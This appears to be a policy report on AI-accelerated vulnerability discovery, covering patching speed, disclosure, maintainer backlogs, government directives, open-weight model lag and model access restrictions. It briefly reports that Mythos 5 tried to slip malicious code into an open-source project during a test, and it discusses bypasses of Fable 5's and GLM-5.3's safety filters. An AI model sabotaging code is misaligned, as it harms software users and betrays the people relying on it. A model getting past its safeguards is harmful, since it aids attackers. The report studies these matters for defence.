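| Machine | Day of installation | Day of exploit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, median fix in early 2026 | 19 | within an hour | about 19 days |
| Firefox, weekly releases | 3.5 on average | within an hour | about 3.5 days on average |
| Firefox, weekly releases, attack on the full browser | 3.5 on average | 2 | about 1.8 days on average |
| Windows, update and restart on day 7 | 7 | within a day | more than 6 days |
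| Windows, forced restart | 11 | within a day | more than 10 days |
| Windows, forced restart, attacker as slow as WannaCry | 11 | 59 | none |

These figures measure days of exposure, and most exposed machines will get through most of those days unharmed. For a zero-day, E is negative because the attacker has the exploit before the fix exists. In that case, faster installation shortens only the part of the exposure that comes after the fix is released.

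### Faster releases and automatic updates

Software companies are already releasing more fixes. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Microsoft expects its monthly batches to keep growing for some time. But a customer who tests each patch by hand now has several times as much testing to do and may fall further behind.

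Automatic updates avoid that problem by skipping the customer's tests. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic told administrators in April to "drive down the time-to-deploy for security updates". Microsoft can also install some fixes without a restart, which would remove the wait until day 11.

The standard example used against rapid patching is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. The security company sent a faulty update to its protection software on customers' Windows machines, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the machines by hand.

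CrowdStrike sent the update to everyone at once, and the fault showed up almost immediately. A trial on 1% of machines for a few hours would probably have caught it. The accident is therefore a better argument for staging updates than for taking a week over them. A company could try an urgent fix on a few machines in the morning and install it on the rest that night, leaving them exposed for about a day. Such a short trial would still miss faults that appear only at the end of the month, when the payroll runs.

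Rapid patching also leaves less time to notice sabotage. In July, a maintainer rejected malicious code that Mythos 5 tried to add to an open-source project during a British government test. If a project ships every change within hours, malicious code that a reviewer misses will reach users just as quickly.

### Keeping a fix out of sight until release

Firefox's 19 days began when Mozilla's developers put the fix in a public repository. If they had kept it private until the release, the period would have started on release day, and users who restarted promptly would have had very little exposure. Users would still have heard about the flaw once they could install the fix, so this differs from shipping a fix without ever announcing the vulnerability, which CISA advises against.

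Keeping a fix secret until release is probably the cheapest improvement available to a company with paid staff. It is harder for an open-source project, where strangers review and test changes in public and other developers need advance notice to build the fix into their own products. The secrecy also ends on release day, and Mythos Preview took only hours to trigger most of the Windows flaws from compiled programs.

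### Patches written by AI

AI models can also write fixes. Anthropic reports that in the three weeks after it released its Claude Security tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. It says the patching was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic does not say how serious the flaws were or how many of the patches needed correcting later.

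A cost model by Pesoli and colleagues helps to show how much an AI-written patch saves. In their model, the cost of each accepted fix is

(generating candidates + validating them + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) ÷ (number of candidates × share that are real).

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 candidate flaws, 90% of them are real, and skilled work costs $100 an hour. These numbers are invented:

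| Stage | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 1,000 candidates | $20 | $20,000 |
| Validate them | 2 hours | $200,000 |
| Prepare fixes and tests for the 900 real flaws | 4 hours | $360,000 |
| Review and release the fixes | 5 hours | $450,000 |

Each fix costs about $1,140. Making the search for vulnerabilities free would save only 2% of that. If a model writes the fixes and tests, so that a person spends half an hour on each fix instead of four hours, the cost falls to about $790, a saving of 31%. Most of the remaining cost is maintainers' time, which nobody pays for in many open-source projects. If the AI-written fixes are sloppy and add an hour to each review, more than a quarter of the saving disappears.

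AI-written patches are therefore most useful to a company like Mozilla, which has staff to review them. Pesoli and colleagues note that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, using a system that also removes duplicate reports, tracks each bug and checks the patches.

### Shorter or longer disclosure deadlines

Security researchers have argued about disclosure deadlines for decades. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how many practitioners wanted to publish flaws openly to force defenders to act, while vendors and coordination centres preferred coordinated disclosure. The usual compromise, which Anthropic follows, is to publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

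AI gives new arguments both for and against rapid patching and disclosure. If attackers and defenders search with similar models, someone else may find the same flaw within weeks, so keeping it secret for 90 days is riskier than it used to be. But some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they need more time to write patches.

Anthropic said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported, and an average over finished patches leaves out the slow ones. Even at two weeks each, a volunteer who fixes one bug at a time can finish only six in 90 days, and would need more than a year for a project with 30 reports.

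A shorter disclosure deadline wouldn't help an overloaded volunteer maintainer, and publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. It makes more sense to set the deadline according to the maintainer's workload, as long as they fix the worst flaws first, and to keep a firm 90 days for well-staffed vendors.

The 45-day wait after a fix is harder to justify. A good model can work out the flaw from the patch, so withholding the details now mainly stops attackers with weaker tools. Withholding them also makes it harder for the hospital's administrator to tell whether the patch is urgent. For software that updates itself, a week or two would probably be enough.

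### Maintainers with too many reports

In April 2026 maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. By 22 May they had patched 97 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported to them, or 6%, according to a mailing list post at Openwall (2026). The disclosure dashboard published by Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, including flaws found by its other models:

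| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent directly by Anthropic | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. The April figure was a percentage of all the flaws the model had found, and calculated the same way, the November figure is 1.7%.

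Between May and November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number of patched flaws by about 23, so the backlog grew, though the rates differed greatly among the 680 projects. These figures somewhat overstate the backlog, because some of the direct reports may be false alarms, maintainers will decide that some real bugs aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic may miss fixes that a project ships without an announcement.

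In May Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to the 90-day window having only recently opened. That explanation no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. The true share may be a little lower, because Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

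In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check later that it has not changed the report. But they cannot use the fingerprint to judge whether an unpublished flaw is serious.

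Outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than they had reported to maintainers. Some of those may be duplicates or bugs that Anthropic reported directly, but the company says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Reporting them all at once would probably just shift the backlog to the volunteer maintainers.

Money is starting to reach the maintainers. At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, on top of free use of its model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund. The fund would come to about $6,900 for every flaw Anthropic has reported, far more than a fix costs in the invented example above. But money alone may not be enough, because a project can't quickly hire someone who knows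 twenty years of its code.

### The federal clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and help rank and distribute patches. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to CyberScoop, the White House said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports and prioritising patches.

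A clearinghouse that sees all the reports could save volunteer maintainers a lot of work by merging duplicates and sending one report with a tested fix. If Anthropic sent maintainers many duplicates of its own findings, several companies scanning the same library will surely send more.

It's unclear whether Gold Eagle does this. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* reported that it coordinates repairs but can't order them, and that officials hadn't specified which agency would lead it or how it would protect the data. A central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a spy. Experts interviewed in Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what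 to patch first. The government does not appear to have published how many flaws have been fixed through Gold Eagle.

The executive order also directs budget officials to look for grant money for people developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. It has no matching instruction for people who repair vulnerabilities, which is an odd choice now that detection has become easy.

### CISA's deadlines

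On 10 June CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to fix flaws. CISA (2026) justified it partly by saying that AI may further reduce the time between a patch and an attack. The directive ranks each flaw by four criteria:

- whether the affected system is open to the internet;
- whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw;
- whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit;
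- how much control a successful attacker gains.

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether anyone has broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Agencies have two weeks or two months to fix less dangerous flaws, Paubox reports, and some flaws can wait for the next system upgrade. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

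Fixing the worst 1% of flaws within three days would do more good than fixing everything else a day or two sooner, so it is a better policy than telling everyone to patch everything faster. CISA officials cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. A flaw goes on the list only after someone has exploited it, so organisations were exposed to attack throughout that time.

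The second criterion is a weakness because it requires that someone has already seen the flaw in use. If attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, they may break into many systems before anybody notices and adds the flaw to the list. Until then, the flaw can't meet all four criteria, however easy it is to automate attacks on it.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The new deadlines bind agencies only from 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. The previous directive did not penalise agencies for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

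Companies that sell cloud services to the government have a stronger reason to comply. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies those services, will impose matching rules from the same date and, after a grace period that ends on 7 March 2027, will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow them. FedRAMP (2026) calls the monthly scans that most of these companies run "insufficient" and tells them to assume an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. That seems the right default given how well models now write exploits.

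### Equipment that cannot hurry

Factories and hospitals often run equipment that has fixed maintenance dates or accepts updates only from its manufacturer. Faster exploit development leaves them exposed for longer. Suppose a water plant installs patches every 90 days, and fixes come out at random times in between. The plant is exposed for an average of 20 days per flaw if an attacker needs 30 days to write an exploit, and 44 days if the attacker needs only one.

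A supplier can't reduce a plant's exposure by releasing fixes every week if the plant installs them only once a quarter. Publishing each fix as soon as it is ready, instead of just before the plant's maintenance date, increases that exposure. A supplier whose customers all patch on known dates might do better to keep a fix private until just before those dates, unless somebody is already exploiting the flaw.

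The plant could patch more often, but it would have to stop the pumps each time, and a bad update could stop them for longer. A three-day patching deadline would be reckless there unless the plant had a spare system to test updates on. Isolating most of these machines from the rest of the network is more realistic.

### When the repair takes years

Some weaknesses lie outside any single program, so a patch cannot fix them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

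A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging secret keys and signing messages. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

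In the same week, US officials urged a faster move because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Changing an encryption method takes years because both ends of every connection must support the new one, and some keys are built into hardware that owners can't update. NIST's 2024 draft plan gave organisations until 2035 to stop using the public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break.

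An attack can also expose old messages, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once he has an attack. Suppose a hospital takes eight years to switch and its records must stay secret for 20. A record sent just before the switch needs protection until year 28. If an attack becomes practical in year 15, an eavesdropper who recorded that message can read it 13 years too early, and nothing the hospital installs in year 15 can prevent this.

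The usual 90-day deadline makes little sense here, because publishing a practical attack after three months would leave everyone exposed for years. Complete secrecy, however, would give them no reason to hurry. The officials chose to announce the urgency and keep the method secret, which is a reasonable compromise, although outsiders can't check whether the urgency is justified. Moving quickly is also risky, since ML-KEM and ML-DSA are themselves lattice methods and the next attack may be better. Organisations about to replace their equipment should buy systems that let them change the encryption method again without replacing the hardware.

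### Needing fewer patches

Some security engineers would rather make flaws rarer or less useful to attackers than race to patch them. Xiao and colleagues, whose figures on exploit times are the best argument for patching quickly, say that "a more durable fix would attack the supply of bugs".

One way is to write software in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which automatically checks operations that older languages leave to the programmer. If the volunteers had written their picture library in Rust, the long caption would normally have stopped the program instead of overwriting neighbouring memory. An attacker could still use such a caption to crash a photo app, but not to take control of it.

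Anthropic's dashboard gives a rough idea of how many flaws memory-safe languages would prevent. About two-thirds of the roughly 95 public vulnerability records it lists are memory errors of the kinds these languages are designed to stop. The share may be lower in software generally, because AI agents find memory errors easily. The other records include login bypasses and faulty checks of security certificates, which a programmer can write in any language. Rust doesn't prevent every memory error either, since it lets programmers switch off some of the checks, and one of the listed memory errors is in Firecracker, a program written in Rust.

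Defenders can also add barriers that make a whole class of exploits fail. Attackers often take control of a program by overwriting the address it will return to after finishing a task. With a hardware shadow stack, the processor keeps a protected second copy of that address and stops the program if the two don't match. Mythos Preview repeatedly failed against barriers of this general kind in Mozilla's sandbox tests.

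Suppose a program has 30 serious flaws a year and each exposes users for ten days, for a total of 300 flaw-days. Patching twice as fast cuts that to 150. Rewriting the program in a memory-safe language cuts it to 100 if that prevents two-thirds of the flaws, and doing both cuts it to 50. The rewrite reduces exposure more than faster patching does, but it may take years and introduce new mistakes, while a vendor such as Mozilla could change its release schedule almost at once. It makes sense to start the rewrite with the parts that read files and messages from strangers, such as the image library.

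Network segmentation and ordinary precautions help even when a patch is late. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs, because they don't depend "on any single patch landing in time". AISI gives similar advice. Many organisations have ignored such advice for years, so it would be unwise to assume they will follow it now.

FedRAMP's rules allow both approaches. A cloud company that can't fully fix a flaw in time may block access to it from the internet, or change the system so that an attacker can no longer automate the exploit, and install the full fix later. CISA has agreed that companies following these rules will meet its directive. A similar rule would suit the water plant, which could disconnect a vulnerable pump controller from the rest of its network today and patch it at the next shutdown.

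## Whether a restriction buys time that defenders can use

Rewriting a program, segmenting a network or installing a patch at a water plant can take months. Withholding a model is meant to give defenders that time. This works only if rivals need a long time to build a similar model and defenders use the delay to fix software. The developer must also be able to give defenders access to the model without giving it to many attackers.

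### How long rivals took to match Mythos Preview

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. Whether that ended Anthropic's lead depends on the skill. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared the two models with the developers' outer filters switched off. On capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, too small a gap to show which is better. On ExploitBench, the test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 40.7%.

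Those ExploitBench percentages include partial credit. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, and the score is the share a model reaches. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, scored 32% without completing an exploit for any of the 41 flaws, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The leading models completed 20 on average.

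OpenAI caught up in exploit writing with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI reported was competitive with Mythos Preview on this benchmark. The model's limited preview began 80 days after Anthropic's announcement, and it was cleared for a broad launch 12 days later. Anthropic's lead over its closest American rival therefore lasted about three months. But OpenAI also had filters and could close accounts, so criminals still had no unrestricted substitute.

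### How far behind open-weight models are

On 13 June, the day after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model to paying subscribers. It published the weights on 16 June. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work and cost roughly half as much to run. The next day, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went further. It argued that open models had closed the gap, and it agreed with the Five Eyes agencies that nobody could now limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

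That was premature for exploit writing. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score, and judged its overall hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model from February.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It measures the months between the release of an open model and that of the older closed model it matches. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer such tests and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

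| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6, on short tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5, on a simulated network | AISI | almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | the best closed models, on a combined index | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Mythos 5, on three simulated networks | AISI, in December | about 5 months |

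A separate estimate by Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, put open models' lag in hacking at about 5.7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in 2026 on its index of overall ability, so open models may be a little further behind in hacking than in general.

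GLM-5.2 had matched models from before the jump in April, and AISI warned that this lag could not predict how long other developers would need to copy the jump itself. Evidence from later models was mixed. In July Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, but it did not finish any exploit on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3, released in August, had a reported ExploitBench score of 54.4%, within three percentage points of CAISI's measurement for Mythos Preview. By late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had written that models with similar abilities "have now arrived".

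Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The best comparison came on 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

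Attackers waited four to seven months after April for a model they could run without supervision, depending on whether GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as the first real equivalent. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told people in April to prepare for such abilities to be widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months". The six-month estimate was about right. IAPS had forecast a Chinese equivalent of Opus 4.6 by September and of Mythos Preview by November or sooner. The first came three months early and the second roughly on time. A government that restricts the next model could reasonably expect a delay of about five months, and would be wise to plan for four.

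### Why GLM-5.2's benchmark win was misleading

Some of the early excitement about GLM-5.2 came from Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested models on one kind of web flaw, the insecure direct object reference. Suppose a hospital's website shows a patient's record at an address that ends in the patient's number. If the site never checks who is asking, any logged-in patient can change the number and read someone else's record.

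The test measured F1, which combines the share of a tool's reports that are correct with the share of the real flaws it finds. For example, a tool that made 20 reports on code with 20 flaws would score 40% if eight reports were correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Anthropic's coding tool scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%.

This flaw is a missing check rather than a dangerous command, so finding it takes careful reading, but exploiting it takes almost no skill. An attacker doesn't have to control what a program writes to memory, combine several flaws or escape a browser's sandbox, which are the abilities that worried people about Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.5 on the web flaw but about half as high on ExploitBench.

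The surrounding software also mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.5's score rose from 20% to 61% when Semgrep ran it inside a system that lists a website's entry points and directs the model to them. Semgrep warned that this was "one task, one dataset, one run", so a two-point lead over Opus 4.6 may be luck. In Semgrep's follow-up, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, two closed models were ahead again.

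GLM-5.2's result matters more for defence than for attack. It found flaws for about 17 cents each, and a hospital that can't send its code to an outside company could run the model on its own machines.

Open models have also been weak at long operations. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on a set of long attack scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so in July. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is less about knowledge of security than about keeping an operation going through setbacks. That weakness would matter less to a criminal who can step in whenever the model gets stuck.

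### Distillation and theft

The lags above include the effect of any distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

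The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. This is plausible because a public model's safeguards block many requests for exploits, so someone who copies its answers will collect a lot of good programming and very little exploit writing. If so, restricting access lengthens the lead in exploit writing, the skill that matters most, because nobody outside the approved group can collect the restricted model's answers.

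But Z.ai seems to have improved its models without relying on copying. Further training alone more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, in about two months. The public had no access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai probably could not have copied many of that model's exploits. It may instead have trained GLM-5.3 on problems where a program can check whether an exploit works. Withholding a model's answers does much less to slow a rival that can generate its own practice than one that depends on copying.

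Theft could end a lead much faster. A thief with an approved partner's password can use the model until somebody notices, while one who gets the weights keeps the model for good and can remove its safeguards. Recorded Future says the China-linked group suspected of getting into Mythos Preview might be able to reproduce the model's abilities, but doesn't say how the group is thought to have got in.

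Adding more defenders as partners increases the risk of theft. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each partner has a 1% chance of leaking access during the lead, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Adding the 70 more that Anthropic wanted would raise it to about 70%.

### What Project Glasswing's members did with the time

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Glasswing's launch partners, mostly large technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

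The clearest result comes from Mozilla. Stokel-Walker reports that its developers fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview in a single version of Firefox, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had helped find two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, ran Mythos Preview on code in critical parts of its network and found it could combine several minor flaws into a serious one. This helps a company decide which minor flaws to fix. Palo Alto Networks said the newest models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

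These companies had early access to an impressive product and may have been inclined to praise it, but the fixes in Firefox are public. Mozilla also said that the model had found no entirely new kind of flaw. It found the kinds of flaws that elite researchers find, but many more of them.

The broadest measure is still Epoch AI's count of serious flaws at 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Those figures will probably rise, because flaws often become public some time after discovery.

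Higher spending could explain much of the increase, especially as OpenAI was also paying for similar work through its Daybreak programme. That would weaken the case for restriction. Holding Mythos Preview back gave defenders something attackers lacked if the model caused the increase, but if the spending did, Anthropic could have achieved much the same by giving away $100 million in credits for Opus 4.6, without withholding anything.

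Epoch's count can't separate these explanations, because it has no comparison group. A useful test would give two teams the same code and budget, one with Mythos Preview and the other with Opus 4.6. Still, spending probably explains most of the extra discoveries, and the better model probably saved people time in checking them.

### How much repair fits into a lead

Finding flaws during a lead is useful only if owners install the fixes before the lead ends. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate, each fix takes two weeks to develop, and owners install fixes on a regular schedule. The table gives the share of those flaws that owners have patched by the time attackers get an equivalent model.

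| Length of lead | Owner updates weekly | Owner updates quarterly |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 81% | 36% |
| 22 weeks | 89% | 61% |

Nine extra weeks hardly matter to someone who uses a browser, but they nearly double the share for a water plant. Organisations that patch slowly therefore most need a restriction to last, but they are also the least likely to be in the programme from the start. If the plant's supplier spends the first nine weeks of a 22-week lead waiting for access, the plant's share is the same as it would be with a 13-week lead.

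Two weeks is also far too optimistic for volunteers. On 2 November, about when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The head start worked well for companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it, but for much open-source software it produced a long list of known flaws that are still unpatched. An attacker with a good open model can now look for the same flaws.

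### What might have happened without a restriction

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and had been freely available for over a month, and little had changed. He expected a leak to cause more security incidents, but thought it would speed up an existing trend rather than cause a sudden break.

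The comparison is flawed because defenders had already been repairing software with Mythos Preview and its rivals for more than four months when GLM-5.3 arrived in August. By then, Mozilla had fixed its 271 Firefox flaws. A quiet September could therefore mean either that the restriction was unnecessary or that it worked.

In late October, developers disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including the PHP programming language and the code-hosting platform GitLab, and some people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his earlier claim but had become nervous about it. He wrote that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also noted that the trouble had so far mostly affected people who run large digital services, and that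 public infrastructure had kept working.

That seems a fair reading of the autumn. It is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's prediction in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". It is weaker evidence that the delay achieved nothing, because we can't know what would have happened if the weights had been on the internet in the spring.

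### Telling defenders from attackers

A company that hosts its own model can choose its users, watch what they do and refuse particular requests. Each method can sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few approved organisations, and it lets individual security professionals apply for an exemption from the filters on its public models. OpenAI privately released a model for security work in April and approved each of the first users of GPT-6 Cyber in November. These checks can establish who applicants are and where they work, but not what they will do with an exploit or whether somebody will steal their accounts.

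Even a good check turns away many honest applicants, because they far outnumber the criminals. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals. The check catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else, perhaps because they work alone or have no employer to vouch for them. It keeps out 90 criminals and 495 defenders, and lets in ten criminals. Those ten may be enough to do serious damage, since one person can sell an exploit to many others. However, they have to act under names the company has verified, which should discourage some of them.

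Monitoring can catch misuse that an identity check misses. A developer who asks for help with one library looks quite different from the North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive requests about known vulnerabilities. But closing an account doesn't remove an exploit the user already has, so monitoring works much better against large, sustained operations than against somebody who needs only one answer.

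Filters on individual requests work poorly because requests for attack and defence look similar. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, which stated no bad intent. A criminal has no reason to state a malicious purpose. Kimi K3 behaved the same way, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

Closed models have stronger filters. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and failed every time against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, Anthropic ran this comparison between a competitor's model and its own, and it tested only simple techniques. The dispute over Fable 5 was about a technique that did work on one of Anthropic's models.

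### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the safety of Fable 5, the public version, depended on its filters. The administration believed that someone could disable the filters and get the full abilities of Mythos 5, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. Recorded Future reports that the White House called this a critical weakness that Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic replied that the bypass did not let Fable 5 do anything meaningfully more dangerous than less advanced models could already do.

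Anthropic and the government disagreed partly because Anthropic was describing what the bypass had produced so far, while the government was worried about what else it might let through. A bypass that produces only ordinary code review is a small problem in itself, but it shows that the filter can fail, and officials had only days of public use from which to judge how badly.

Anthropic then changed the safeguards to block the bypass and warned that they would now block some harmless requests too. This apparently satisfied the White House, which lifted the controls on 30 June. Even before the change, security researchers had complained that Fable 5's filters got in the way of legitimate work. The change therefore made the model safer by the government's standard but somewhat less useful to the defenders who were supposed to benefit from the head start.

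Recorded Future doubts that anyone will ever find a permanent fix for such bypasses, because of how language models work. If that is right, a rule that takes a model offline whenever somebody finds a bypass would eventually take every capable model offline. A better test would be how much a bypass gives an attacker that he couldn't get elsewhere, and how quickly the developer can close it. By that test, the case for taking Fable 5 offline was weak on the public evidence, though officials may have known more than they published.

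### Who is left out

Anthropic has not named all the organisations in Glasswing, so IAPS could not tell how much of the help reached open-source maintainers directly. Price is a barrier even for those with access. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, and few independent researchers will spend thousands of dollars to find flaws for a project that pays little or nothing for reports. Someone who finds a serious flaw can earn far more by selling it to a broker or a criminal than by reporting it.

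IAPS wants public money used to correct this. It points to a German programme, Sovereign Tech Resilience, that pays researchers to find flaws and maintainers to fix them. It also proposes a version of Glasswing for industrial equipment, run by America's national laboratories with AI companies and equipment makers. Both are sensible, but neither could be set up from nothing within a five-month lead, so they would have to be in place before the next model that somebody wants to hold back.

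A foreign defender, such as a bank in Germany, may have excellent engineers and enough money and still lose access to a model overnight because of a US government decision. Stokel-Walker warns that companies and infrastructure operators abroad may turn to weaker tools, Chinese models or workarounds that are harder to monitor. An attacker who gets into a foreign supplier may also be able to reach its American customers.

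Open-weight releases eventually give all these people a model they can use, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A volunteer maintainer or a hospital in Portugal can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without permission. But criminals get it on the same day, so the restriction gives these defenders no head start. They benefit from the delay only through the repairs others made in the meantime. Those repairs help a hospital a good deal if it runs mostly on Firefox and Windows, but very little if it depends on an old records system that no Glasswing member examined.

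## Where a threshold could be set and how it would be measured

A government that wants to hold back future models needs a way to decide which ones to restrict. Recorded Future points out that officials restricted Fable 5 in June without naming a threshold that would show it was riskier than comparable models already on sale. Several thresholds are possible, and a model can easily exceed one and fall below another.

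### Training compute

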